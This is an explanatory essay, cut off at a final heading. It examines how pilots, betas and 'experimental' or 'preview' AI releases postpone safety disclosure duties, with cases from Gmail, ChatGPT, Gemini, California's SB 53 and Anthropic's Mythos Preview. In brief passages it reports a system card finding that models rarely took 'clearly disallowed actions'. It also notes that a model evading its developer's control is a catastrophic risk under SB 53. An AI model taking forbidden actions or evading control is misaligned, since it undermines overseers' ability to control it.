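# Preventing pilots, previews and research releases from becoming permanent exemptions

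## How temporary release categories suspend ordinary rules

A temporary release category is a status, such as beta, preview, pilot or sandbox test, under which a product reaches users before it meets all the ordinary rules. Software companies have used such labels for decades, and AI developers now put them on chatbots and models. Regulators run their own versions. In 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced a "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which a regulator supervises a time-limited test of a new product, sometimes under relaxed rules. The idea has since spread from finance to self-driving cars and legal services, and by 2023 there were about 100 such schemes worldwide, according to *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025). Medicine has similar arrangements for drugs that patients need before the usual trials are complete.

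Each of these arrangements depends on a promise that the relief will end. Some end on time, but others run for years with far more users than planned.

### Why developers and regulators want a middle stage

Some faults appear only in use. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it already knew that the chatbot gave wrong answers that sounded plausible, changed its answer when a user rephrased the question, and sometimes complied with harmful requests. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) also asked for feedback on "issues that we are not already aware of", especially harmful outputs in everyday, non-adversarial conditions. A few thousand users will find some faults that testers missed because nobody had thought to test for them.

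The other reason for suspending rules is that many duties cost about the same however many people use the product. A firm that wants to try an idea on 500 customers may face nearly the same licence application and audit as a firm with 500,000, and may drop the idea before learning whether it works.

Regulators can learn from the trial too. In *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, Ranchordás (2021) gives the example of letting drivers on certain motorways exceed the speed limit by 20 km/h at weekends for a fixed period. The authorities compare traffic flow and air quality with roads where the ordinary limit still applies. After a sandbox test, a financial regulator can ask whether the rules it set aside were necessary to protect consumers.

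Allen doubts that relief from the rules is what makes sandboxes valuable. A 2019 report by the UN Secretary-General's special advocate for inclusive finance and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which Allen cites, found that regulators could resolve most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without any live test, and that advice offices might achieve similar results for less money. The favourable studies of sandboxes mostly measure how much capital firms raise and how many patents they obtain, which reveals little about their customers. So the case for early testing is stronger than the case for exempting the tester, although testing and exemption often come together.

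### Three routes to an exemption

A product can be exempt from a rule because of the label its developer chose, because the law's definitions exclude it, or because an authority granted a waiver. These routes differ most in who decides when the exemption ends.

Developers can label a release "beta" or "experimental" without any authority's approval, and the label alone changes no legal duty. The label matters when a duty depends on it, as when a company has promised to publish safety documents for its finished products and treats a preview as unfinished. Google did this in 2025 when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" before publishing the model card (the developer's published document on a model's capabilities, safety tests and limits). Because the developer decides when to remove the label, it also decides when the duty begins.

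A legislature can write an exclusion into the scope of a law. The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development on AI systems before they are placed on the market or put into service, though it makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the exclusion does not cover. "Placing on the market" means first supplying a system in the Union for distribution or use in a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Developers do not apply for the exclusion, and it has no fixed end date. It ends when the developer does something that brings the system under the law, and disputes are about whether that has happened.

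A waiver is an authority's decision not to apply a named rule to a named applicant, usually for a fixed period and on conditions. The standard example is the FCA's sandbox, which opened in 2016. It let qualifying companies test new products under supervision "with temporary relief from certain compliance requirements", according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). A waiver leaves a record and lapses unless an official acts. Ranchordás reports that early sandboxes ran for 6 to 12 months in the United Kingdom and up to two years in France.

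Not every sandbox grants a waiver, however. The French data protection authority's sandbox gives firms advice but leaves data protection law fully in force. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) cites a comparison of sandbox regulations in which early guidance was the main aspect and exemption a minor one.

### Trigger, expiry, conversion, renewal and permanent adoption

Suppose a regulator lets a firm test a lending app on 500 customers for twelve months without the licence that lenders ordinarily need. The first loan to a member of the public is the *trigger* for the licensing duty, the event that makes it apply. The waiver suspends the duty even though the firm has made that loan.

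Under *expiry*, the exemption ends after the twelve months, and the firm must comply or withdraw the app. Under *conversion*, the firm obtains the licence and carries on under the ordinary rules. Under *renewal*, the regulator grants another twelve months, and the firm still has no licence. Under *permanent adoption*, the legislature changes the law so that any firm may make such loans without a licence.

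Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation*, a study of American statutes with end dates, that a temporary law differs formally from a permanent one only in that it lapses if the legislature does nothing. An end date forces a decision about renewal but doesn't determine the outcome. Congress banned certain assault weapons in 1994 for ten years, and the ban lapsed on schedule despite proposals to make it permanent. By contrast, Congress extended the temporary provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act for three months in late 2005 and renewed most of them in March 2006.

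### Four ways an exemption outlasts its reason

A temporary exemption most easily becomes permanent when it has no end date, because it then continues until someone acts to end it. Gersen observes that blocking the repeal of a law is almost certainly easier than passing a new one, and the same advantage protects an undated exemption. A developer has little reason to remove a label such as "preview" until keeping it becomes a disadvantage.

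Where a date exists, the holder can seek one renewal after another. Gersen sets out what a law is worth to those who benefit from it, and the arithmetic carries over to exemptions. Let the benefit be v each year, and let a benefit one year away be worth a fraction δ of the same benefit today. A permanent exemption is then worth

v + δv + δ²v + … = v/(1 − δ).

With δ at 0.9, a permanent exemption is worth 10v, while a two-year exemption is worth v + 0.9v, or 1.9v. The holder of a two-year waiver stands to gain a further 8.1v by making it permanent, more than four times the value of the original grant, and so has reason to lobby for it. Refusing has visible consequences for the official, since customers lose a service and a failing firm can blame the regulator by name. The harm from an extension is diffuse and may not surface for years, so another twelve months can look like the cautious choice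 every time.

The wording of an exemption can also stay the same while the product it covers grows. An exemption that made sense for 500 customers may still be in force when there are five million. By then people rely on the product for their records, routines and sometimes their businesses, so it is harder to withdraw, and it could also do more harm.

Canadian crypto trading platforms left a regulatory sandbox on paper without moving fully to the ordinary rules. Allen reports research by the law professor Doug Sarro, who found that provincial securities regulators kept using sandbox tools to oversee the platforms "long after these firms' (nominal) exit from that sandbox". Sarro also found that the regulators tended to act on a risk only when it resembled a familiar one from the securities business, or after harm to consumers had drawn public attention to their inaction. This example covers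 only one sector in one country.

Finally, a government may adopt the exemption as permanent law without evaluating the trial. If it has already announced the reform, it has little to gain from a result that might embarrass it. In 2019 the French Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, reviewed two decades of legal experiments and found methodological faults in most of them. Ranchordás recounts that authorities had extended measures to everyone before evaluating them, in some cases before the experiment was over. Some "experiments" served to support decisions politicians had already taken.

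Poor information makes this easier. Gersen notes that private interests often know more than legislators about the issue and have reason to hide whatever hurts their case. Allen adds a problem specific to sandboxes. A regulator that has selected and nurtured a firm can become its "cheerleader", which makes the regulator less objective about the firm and less willing to share what it learns.

If a good trial shows that a rule protected nobody, the legislature should drop the rule permanently. French constitutional case law offers a usable test of a good trial. The legislature must define in advance the nature and scope of the experiment, and the evaluation that will lead it to keep, change, extend or abandon the measure, so there must be some possible result that would end it. The French financial regulator has complained that sandboxes put selected newcomers under lighter rules than equally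 innovative rivals outside them. Permanent adoption should therefore change the general law for everyone, because renewing the same few firms' waivers prolongs that inequality.

Scholars disagree about whether end dates produce such evaluations. Gersen argues that an end date brings legislators back to the question with better information and lets them punish lobbyists who misled them the first time, but concedes that legislators may give a measure less scrutiny because it is temporary. Kysar (2011) rejects the main claim, arguing that sunset provisions (clauses that end a law on a set date) do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The French record fits Kysar's view better, because authorities acted before the evidence was available even though the experiments were meant to be limited in time. An end date looks like a weak safeguard unless someone is also required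 to collect the evidence.

### Gmail's beta label, 2004 to 2009

The release labels on Gmail and ChatGPT show this drift in practice, though neither suspended a specific AI safety law. Gmail was an email service, and the EU's AI Act was still a proposal when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. General law, such as privacy and consumer protection rules, applied to both products whatever their makers called them.

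Google announced Gmail on 1 April 2004 as a preview for "a handful of users", in a press release reprinted in ScienceBlog's *Google to launch 1G email service* (2004). Google executive Rosing told CNN Money (2004) that the formal launch would come in "weeks to months", but Gmail kept its beta label for more than five years. Google first admitted new users by invitation, then opened sign-up to everyone in February 2007.

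By July 2009, the beta label no longer described Gmail. The service had 36.9 million monthly visitors in the United States, up from 25.3 million a year earlier, according to comScore figures in InformationWeek's *Google Gmail Passes AOL, Becoming Third Most Popular E-mail* (2009). About 1.75 million businesses were using Google Apps, the office suite that included Gmail. The business suite had come with a service guarantee and round-the-clock support since its launch two years before. In a blog post quoted in HotHardware's *Google Apps Exit Beta. Seriously!*, Google wrote that the suite had met or exceeded all the other standards of non-beta software for that whole time.

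Google removed the beta label from Gmail on 7 July 2009, and no technical milestone explains the date. Coleman (2009), in *Gmail leaves beta, launches "Back to Beta" Labs feature*, listed many earlier points at which people had expected the label to go, including open sign-up and the expansion to 53 languages, and reported a view that the meaning of "beta" had become debatable. Matt Glotzbach, a director of product management, conceded in a remark quoted by The Next Web that Google had lacked "a consistent set of policies or definitions around beta".

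Google dropped the beta label from Google Apps when the label began to hinder sales. Large companies hesitated to run their business on something called a beta, and Sheth (2009), in *Paving the road to Apps adoption in large enterprises*, wrote that Google was dropping the label to remove any doubt that the suite was mature. Users who missed it could switch on a setting called "Back to Beta", which put the word back on their screens.

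### ChatGPT's research preview, November 2022

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It had trained the model to produce fewer harmful and untruthful outputs, and it used a filter to warn of or block some unsafe content. As part of the research, it also ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. But in the launch announcement, OpenAI gave no end date, set no limit on the number of users, and named no finding that would end the preview.

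Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported that ChatGPT had a million users within five days of launch. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, about two months after launch. That estimate is worldwide, so it isn't directly comparable with Gmail's American figures, but ChatGPT clearly grew faster.

Developers need many users to find unknown faults, but surely not 100 million. Past some point, each additional user teaches the developer little but is still exposed to the remaining faults. Gmail took years to become too widely used to count as a beta, so a regulator would have had ample time to notice. ChatGPT's preview reached 100 million users in about two months, so a regulator who reviewed it once a year would first have looked at it about ten months later.

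## Google's "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable language model, without a safety report. Ten months earlier, it had promised to assess the risks of such models before deploying them and to be open about how it did so. The dispute that followed was largely about whether an experimental release counts as deployment.

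### What Google had promised

Google made the promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 (some news reports wrongly say February). It was one of sixteen companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May. The commitments are voluntary. They cover "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Four passages in the archived text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), bear on the case:

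- Paragraph I commits companies to assess risks at every stage, "including before deploying that model or system". They should also consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate", such as independent testers and their home governments.
- Paragraph VII commits them to "public transparency" about how they carry this out, unless publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.
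- Paragraph VIII commits them to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing their models' risks.
- In the preamble, they undertake to "publicly report" what a model can do, its limitations, and its appropriate and inappropriate uses.

The text does not define "deploying" or set a deadline for reporting on a model. Its only deadline is for publishing a general safety framework, by the next summit, in France.

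Google had also made an earlier, clearer pledge at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all major public releases of models more powerful than the existing state of the art. Nolan and Kahn (2025) judged in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly covered. Because the pledge applies to public releases, a developer cannot easily escape it by arguing about the word "deploy".

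### Twenty-two days without a model card

Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Kavukcuoglu (2025), claimed in the launch announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, that the experimental model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". People could use it at first in Google AI Studio, a website for developers, or through a paid Gemini Advanced subscription, according to Engadget's *Google releases Gemini 2.5 AI model for complex thinking*. Within days Google extended it to free Gemini users. TIME put their number in the hundreds of millions and quoted Google's explanation on X: "we want to get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap".

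On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer when Fortune asked whether British or American government evaluators had tested it too.

A day later Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that Google had already run safety tests but had not published the card because it considered the release experimental. According to TIME's summary of the explanation, Google releases such models in a limited way to collect feedback and improve them, and publishes the card at the production launch. On this account, the duty to publish begins at general availability, when a developer offers a product as finished.

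On 4 April Google began charging developers for the model under a new label, "preview". The experimental version stayed free, with lower limits on use, according to Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Both versions had the date 25 March in their technical names, which suggests that only the label and the price had changed. Google's release notes for developers show that the paid preview began twelve days before the card appeared on 16 April, although campaigners later dated the preview to the day of the card's release.

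Twenty-two days after the first release, Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). The company wrote that it had carried out safety evaluations and adversarial testing "prior to release". The card gave a few automated results, such as a fall of 3.6 percentage points in violations of Google's text safety policies compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro. It listed tests for dangerous capabilities but not their results, and it mentioned no outside testers. A detailed technical report would follow only once the Gemini 2.5 series was generally available.

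Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington, called the card "meager" and suspected that Google had not finished its safety testing. Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version. The new version reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. The model became generally available on 17 June, and a longer report followed later that month.

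### The letter from 60 parliamentarians

In an open letter on 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the company's head. The signatories asked the company to accept that "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed", to give a timeline for publishing the safety reports of all future models, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each one, with dates.

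Google DeepMind answered that it was fulfilling its commitments. A spokesperson said that its models went through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The company also told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March, but TIME's report doesn't give the exact date it was shared. The report names three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and gives no dates for them either.

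### Did the label excuse the delay?

Google's claim to have tested the model before release is plausible. The benchmark results in the card date from March, and Google got them from the experimental version. But for three weeks the public had only Google's word that it had done any safety tests, and for almost five weeks the public had no detailed results on dangerous capabilities. If Google had published its results on 25 March, Bankston's suspicion would have been easy to check.

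Google did not clearly break paragraph I by giving the AI Security Institute late access. The commitments require companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and they define a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. Google's home government is therefore that of the United States, although Google DeepMind is based in London. But an evaluator that receives a model after release cannot influence the decision to release it, and informing that decision is much of the purpose of assessing risks "before deploying".

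Gathering feedback is a good reason to release a model early, but publishing the results of finished tests would not have reduced that feedback. Google's card for the preview contained benchmark scores from the experimental version, which weakens the argument that a card published earlier would have become outdated if the model changed before production.

Paragraph I's duty to assess risks also refers to deployment. If experimental releases don't count as deployment, a company could give an untested model to hundreds of millions of people and still comply. Google never claimed that exemption. It said that it had tested the model first, and its safety council had made the release decision. In practice, Google treated the experimental release as a full release when deciding what to test, but not when deciding what to publish.

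The commitments require companies to "publicly report" capabilities and limitations but set no deadline, so Google's model card, published after 22 days, meets the literal requirement. So would a card published after two years, when the model might no longer be in use. Information that late would be of little value to the public, and most readers would take the promise to mean publication at about the time people start using the model. If the companies wanted a grace period, they could have written one into the commitments.

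The critics' best textual argument concerns paragraph VIII. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* alleges that Google breached the spirit of paragraph I but explicitly violated paragraph VIII, because it would not say whether governments were involved in testing, even when reporters asked. Google could answer that this paragraph has no deadline either, and that it eventually named its testers. But the duty is to "explain", and Google gave no explanation in early April, then mentioned unnamed testers, and confirmed the institute's role only in August. That looks like a breach for at least those months, and the experimental label doesn't affect this, since the model had been generally available since June.

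Some developers did worse than Google. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had published no safety report for it by the end of August. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for Deep Research, released in February 2025, and declined to publish one for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Like "experimental", that is a label the developer applies itself, but it had a longer effect than Google's because OpenAI planned no report at all.

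A requirement to publish everything on release day might also lead staff to rush the tests or shorten the report to meet the date. A grace period of, say, 30 days would deal with that, and Google's first card would have met it. If an exemption instead lasts until the developer removes a label, there is no fixed date by which the developer must publish.

### What Google has done since

The clearest example of that risk is an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released as experimental on 5 February 2025 and later scheduled for shutdown on 9 December. It never became generally available, so under Doshi's explanation a model card was never due. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, has no card for it, only a note that Google released it "as an experimental model only".

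The table covers Google's main models from Gemini 2.5 Pro onwards. Most release dates come from the notes for developers, which run up to 13 October 2026. The list of model cards gives only the date of each card's latest update. If that date is the model's release date, the card came out no later than the model.

| Model | First access | Label at first | Model card | Days to card | General availability | Days from first access |
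|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | Experimental | 16 Apr 2025 | 22 | 17 Jun 2025 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 Apr 2025 | Preview | First date not found | Unknown | 17 Jun 2025 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | Preview | 18 Nov 2025 | 0 | Never; shut down 9 Mar 2026 | 111 (to shutdown) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 Dec 2025 | Preview | 17 Dec 2025 | 0 | None listed by 13 Oct 2026 | At least 300 |
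| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | Preview | 19 Feb 2026 | 0 | None listed by 13 Oct 2026 | At least 236 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 Mar 2026 | Preview | 3 Mar 2026 | 0 | 7 May 2026 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | None | 19 May 2026 | 0 | 19 May 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 Jul 2026 | None | 21 Jul 2026 | 0 | 21 Jul 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | None | 13 Aug 2026 | 0 | 13 Aug 2026 | 0 |
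| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 Sep 2026 | None | 2 Sep 2026 | 0 | 2 Sep 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 (any earlier access not found) | None | 13 Oct 2026 | 0 | 13 Oct 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late Oct 2026 (selected users); 10 Nov 2026 (wider) | Limited preview | Date not found | Unknown | Date not found | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 Nov 2026 | Not found | Date not found | Unknown | Date not found | Unknown |

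Google's practice on model cards did change. From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon, every model in the table had a card on the day of release, including the four that began as previews. Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro after 111 days without making it generally available, so under the 2025 explanation it would have needed no card.

The documents also became fuller. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that it includes more essential information than earlier cards. Google DeepMind also produced a separate report on the model's severe risks, which examined how far the model could lower the cost of major cyber attacks.

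It is harder to tell why Google changed. It published the Gemini 3 Pro model card on release day, less than three months after the parliamentarians' letter, but California had also passed a disclosure law that September, with its own definition of "deploy". Publishing on release day largely meets the signatories' demand for timely reports. The dates don't show whether outsiders tested the models before release, which was their other complaint.

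Previews did not become shorter. When Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro, it redirected developers' requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, another preview, which resembles renewing a preview more than converting it to a general release. Google's newest Pro model was always a preview for 329 days, from 18 November 2025 until the release of Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026. In January 2026, Google made Gemini 3 Pro the default for developers who asked for the latest Pro model. The preview label no longer delayed the model card, but any promise that still depends on general availability, as the detailed technical report did in 2025, could remain unfulfilled throughout such a period.

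Google did limit access to its preview of Gemini 4 Carbon, as Anthropic had done with Claude Mythos Preview earlier in 2026. Google announced the model on 28 October 2026 in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) and gave it first to a select group of cybersecurity defenders, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026). Thirteen days later, on 10 November, it opened the model to businesses, paying developers and AI Ultra subscribers. A safety duty triggered by public access would have begun on that date, but one triggered by any access outside the company would have begun in October.

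## When limited access counts as deployment: California's SB 53 and Claude Mythos Preview

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, counts access outside the developer's company as deployment, unless the access is for testing. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

That spring Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave selected partners a powerful model it had decided not to release to everyone. The release raised questions under SB 53 and separate ones under Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, which attaches a duty to models the company "publicly" deploys but does not define public deployment.

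### What SB 53 requires, and when

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers face the law's civil penalties.

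SB 53 defines "deploy" as giving a third party access to a model "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". It does not depend on the product's label, its price or the number of users, so giving a free beta to a single outside company can count as deployment.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Every report must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A model card or system card with this information is enough.

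If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025, the label "experimental" would not have delayed the report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, provided that Google had trained the model with enough computing power for the law to apply. When a developer later drops such a label, it must publish a new report only if it has substantially modified the model. Large developers set their own criteria for "substantially modified" in a safety framework that they must publish and follow.

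Use by the developer's own staff is not deployment, since it involves no third party. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports in writing. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so the public learns nothing from them about a model that stays inside the company.

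Some duties apply whether or not the developer has deployed the model. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.

### An exclusion without a time limit

The exclusion for evaluation is useful because a large developer's report has to describe the role outside evaluators played. If giving them the model counted as deployment, the report would be due before they had started work.

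But the exclusion has no limit on time or the number of testers. A developer that relies on it does not have to notify anyone or record its reasons. The attorney general, who alone can sue for the civil penalties, might learn of a doubtful "evaluation" only from a journalist or an employee. SB 53 does protect employees who work on serious safety risks if they report violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

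Access for outside evaluators may also fall outside both kinds of reporting. It isn't deployment, so no transparency report is due, and it isn't clearly "internal use", so the confidential summaries may not cover it. A long evaluation programme with hundreds of outsiders could therefore run without regular reports on its risks, although the duty to report incidents would still apply.

The California Legislature anticipated that some of SB 53's definitions could become outdated. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this review does not cover the definition of "deploy".

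### The same definition in New York

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster expects the amendment to ease compliance for large developers that operate in several states (*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same wording as California's law for the definition of "deploy" and its exclusion. The two laws differ more in how officials can enforce and develop them.

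| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Limits on evaluation access | None | None |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the regulator accepts |
| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a finding or reasonable belief that one has occurred |
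| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Regulator's power to make rules | Only to accept federal incident-reporting standards as equivalent | General power to implement the law |

New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. Because this includes developing a model, a developer cannot avoid filing by calling its release an evaluation. The statement would identify the companies building frontier models in New York, but it gives only their names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so the regulator would not know who was testing the models.

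The rule-making power could matter more. New York's regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, may consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. It might be able to require developers to give notice of long evaluation programmes, but it could not rewrite the definition.

### Four previews under the "primary purpose" test

Suppose a developer pays 20 specialists to attack a new model for six weeks and write up what they find. This is evaluation, so no transparency report is due. That would still be true with 2,000 specialists or a two-year test, as long as testing remained the main purpose. A report would be due if the specialists kept their access afterwards and used the model for their ordinary work.

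Now suppose that 500 companies receive a "preview" and use it to write software and answer customers' questions. The developer studies their complaints and fixes faults, as software companies also do with finished products. The companies have the model because they want to use it, so the developer has deployed it, even if their contracts have an end date. The report is due by the day the first company gets access.

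A free public beta that collects feedback is a less certain case. The exclusion seems to refer to the developer's purpose in giving access, and a developer may sincerely want to find faults, as OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT as a research preview. Yet most people use a chatbot to get something done, and few send comments. If wanting feedback were enough, almost any release could qualify as an evaluation, and the reporting duty would cover very little. The California Legislature also told courts to interpret the act liberally to further its purposes, which include public transparency. A court would probably treat the beta as deployment. Offering it for free would not help the developer, just as it would not under the EU concept of placing on the market.

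The hardest case is a partner programme with both purposes. Forty organisations use the model to find security flaws in their own code, and each sends the developer a monthly report on the model's mistakes. A court would have to decide which purpose was primary. It could look at whether the contracts require any testing, who pays whom, how the partners' staff spend their time, and whether access ends once the developer has its answers.

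SB 53 refers to making a model available to "a third party", so giving a single partner access mainly to use the model would count as deployment, even if the other 39 partners were genuine evaluators.

A programme might also shift from mostly tests in March to mostly routine work by June. The report would arguably become due when the main purpose changed, but the developer could reply that only the purpose on the day it first gave access matters. SB 53 doesn't settle the point, and it sets no date for checking whether the purpose has changed.

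### Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026

Claude Mythos Preview was a programme of this mixed kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that early signs in training pointed to very strong capabilities. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) before allowing widespread use by staff, to gain assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Internal use of an early version began on 24 February.

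In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This ability could help defenders repair software but could also help attackers break in, so Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available. It instead offered the model to partners on terms that restricted its use to cybersecurity.

Anthropic announced the partner programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. An online post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required by their RSP*, quotes the announcement at length. The programme had eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic had also given access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model "for several weeks", so their access began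 in about March. The announcement does not show when the other organisations' access began.

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic published the system card, which is about 245 pages long. It was the company's first for a model it had not made generally available as a commercial product. The card covers tests of dangerous capabilities, alignment and ordinary conversation. Anthropic reported rare cases of its models taking "clearly disallowed actions". Late in its evaluations, it also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate what the models could do.

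This is much fuller disclosure than a rule triggered by general availability would have produced. Under such a rule, Anthropic could have published nothing in April and waited until June, when it made Claude Fable 5 generally available. Google relied on such a rule in 2025, and one of its experimental models never received a card. Anthropic wrote that it thought documenting Mythos Preview was important "despite the lack of general access".

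### Had Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview under SB 53?

Anthropic had probably deployed the model under SB 53 by 7 April, assuming its training exceeded 10^26 operations. The partners were using the model to find flaws in their own software, which is "use" in the ordinary sense, and restricting them to one field doesn't turn their work into an evaluation of the model. Anthropic's card also contains several of the items SB 53 requires, including a contact route, the type of output, the restrictions on use and the role of outside testers. Anthropic published the card on 7 April, which was on time if it deployed the model that day.

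The weeks before the announcement are harder to judge. As quoted in the post, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the card, describes an early release to "external customers via a limited research access program". That wording suggests both use ("customers") and evaluation ("research access"). If the launch partners received the model mainly to test it, the exclusion applied and no report was yet due. If they received it mainly to secure their own systems, the report was due when the first of them got access.

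The contracts would help decide this, but they are not public. No authority has found that Anthropic violated SB 53. The exclusion requires no notice, so there is no official record of how the company classified the early access.

### The dispute over "publicly deploy"

The public argument has been about Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. A breach of the RSP is not automatically a breach of SB 53. The statute penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework, but Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

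Version 3.0 of the RSP took effect on 24 February, the day staff began using Mythos Preview. It commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. If the company "publicly" deploys a model between reports that it judges significantly more capable than those in the latest one, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis. It must do the same within 30 days of "determining" that a model in internal use could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

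Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April. If the launch partners' access in March was public deployment, the discussion was weeks late.

The case for a breach relies mainly on Anthropic's own words. In the system card, Anthropic explained the discussion by citing the RSP's rule for a newly released model that is "significantly more capable", and stated that Mythos Preview met that description. The post infers that Anthropic regarded the restricted release as public deployment. If access for 40 further organisations counted, the post argues, there is no principled reason to exclude earlier access for Apple, Google and Microsoft, especially as a misbehaving model inside those companies could affect much of the internet. The RSP also has rules only for "internally" and "publicly" deployed models. If partner access is neither, a model could go to dozens of outside companies without triggering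 a discussion.

The ordinary meaning of "public" supports the opposite reading. One commenter on the post argued that a model is publicly deployed when a member of the general public can use it, and the general public could not use Mythos Preview. The commenter suggested that the passage in the card might be left over from an earlier card, or from a time when Anthropic planned a wider release. The card is inconsistent about whether the model was released. It describes a decision "to release the model to a small number of partners", but a footnote explains that a heading differs from earlier cards because "the model has not been released". Anthropic may have published a discussion that it was not required to publish.

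Anthropic has the stronger argument on the wording, because few people would call a service public if only invited companies could use it. The critics' reading fits the rule's purpose better, since outside organisations were relying on a model whose risks Anthropic had not yet discussed in public. Another commenter rejected the literal defence and thought that a company that writes ambiguous commitments should not benefit from the ambiguity. That is a fair standard for a voluntary promise, whose main value is that outsiders can rely on it, but it does not make the breach clear. Even the author concluded only that Anthropic had "probably messed up".

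### The 30-day rule for internal use

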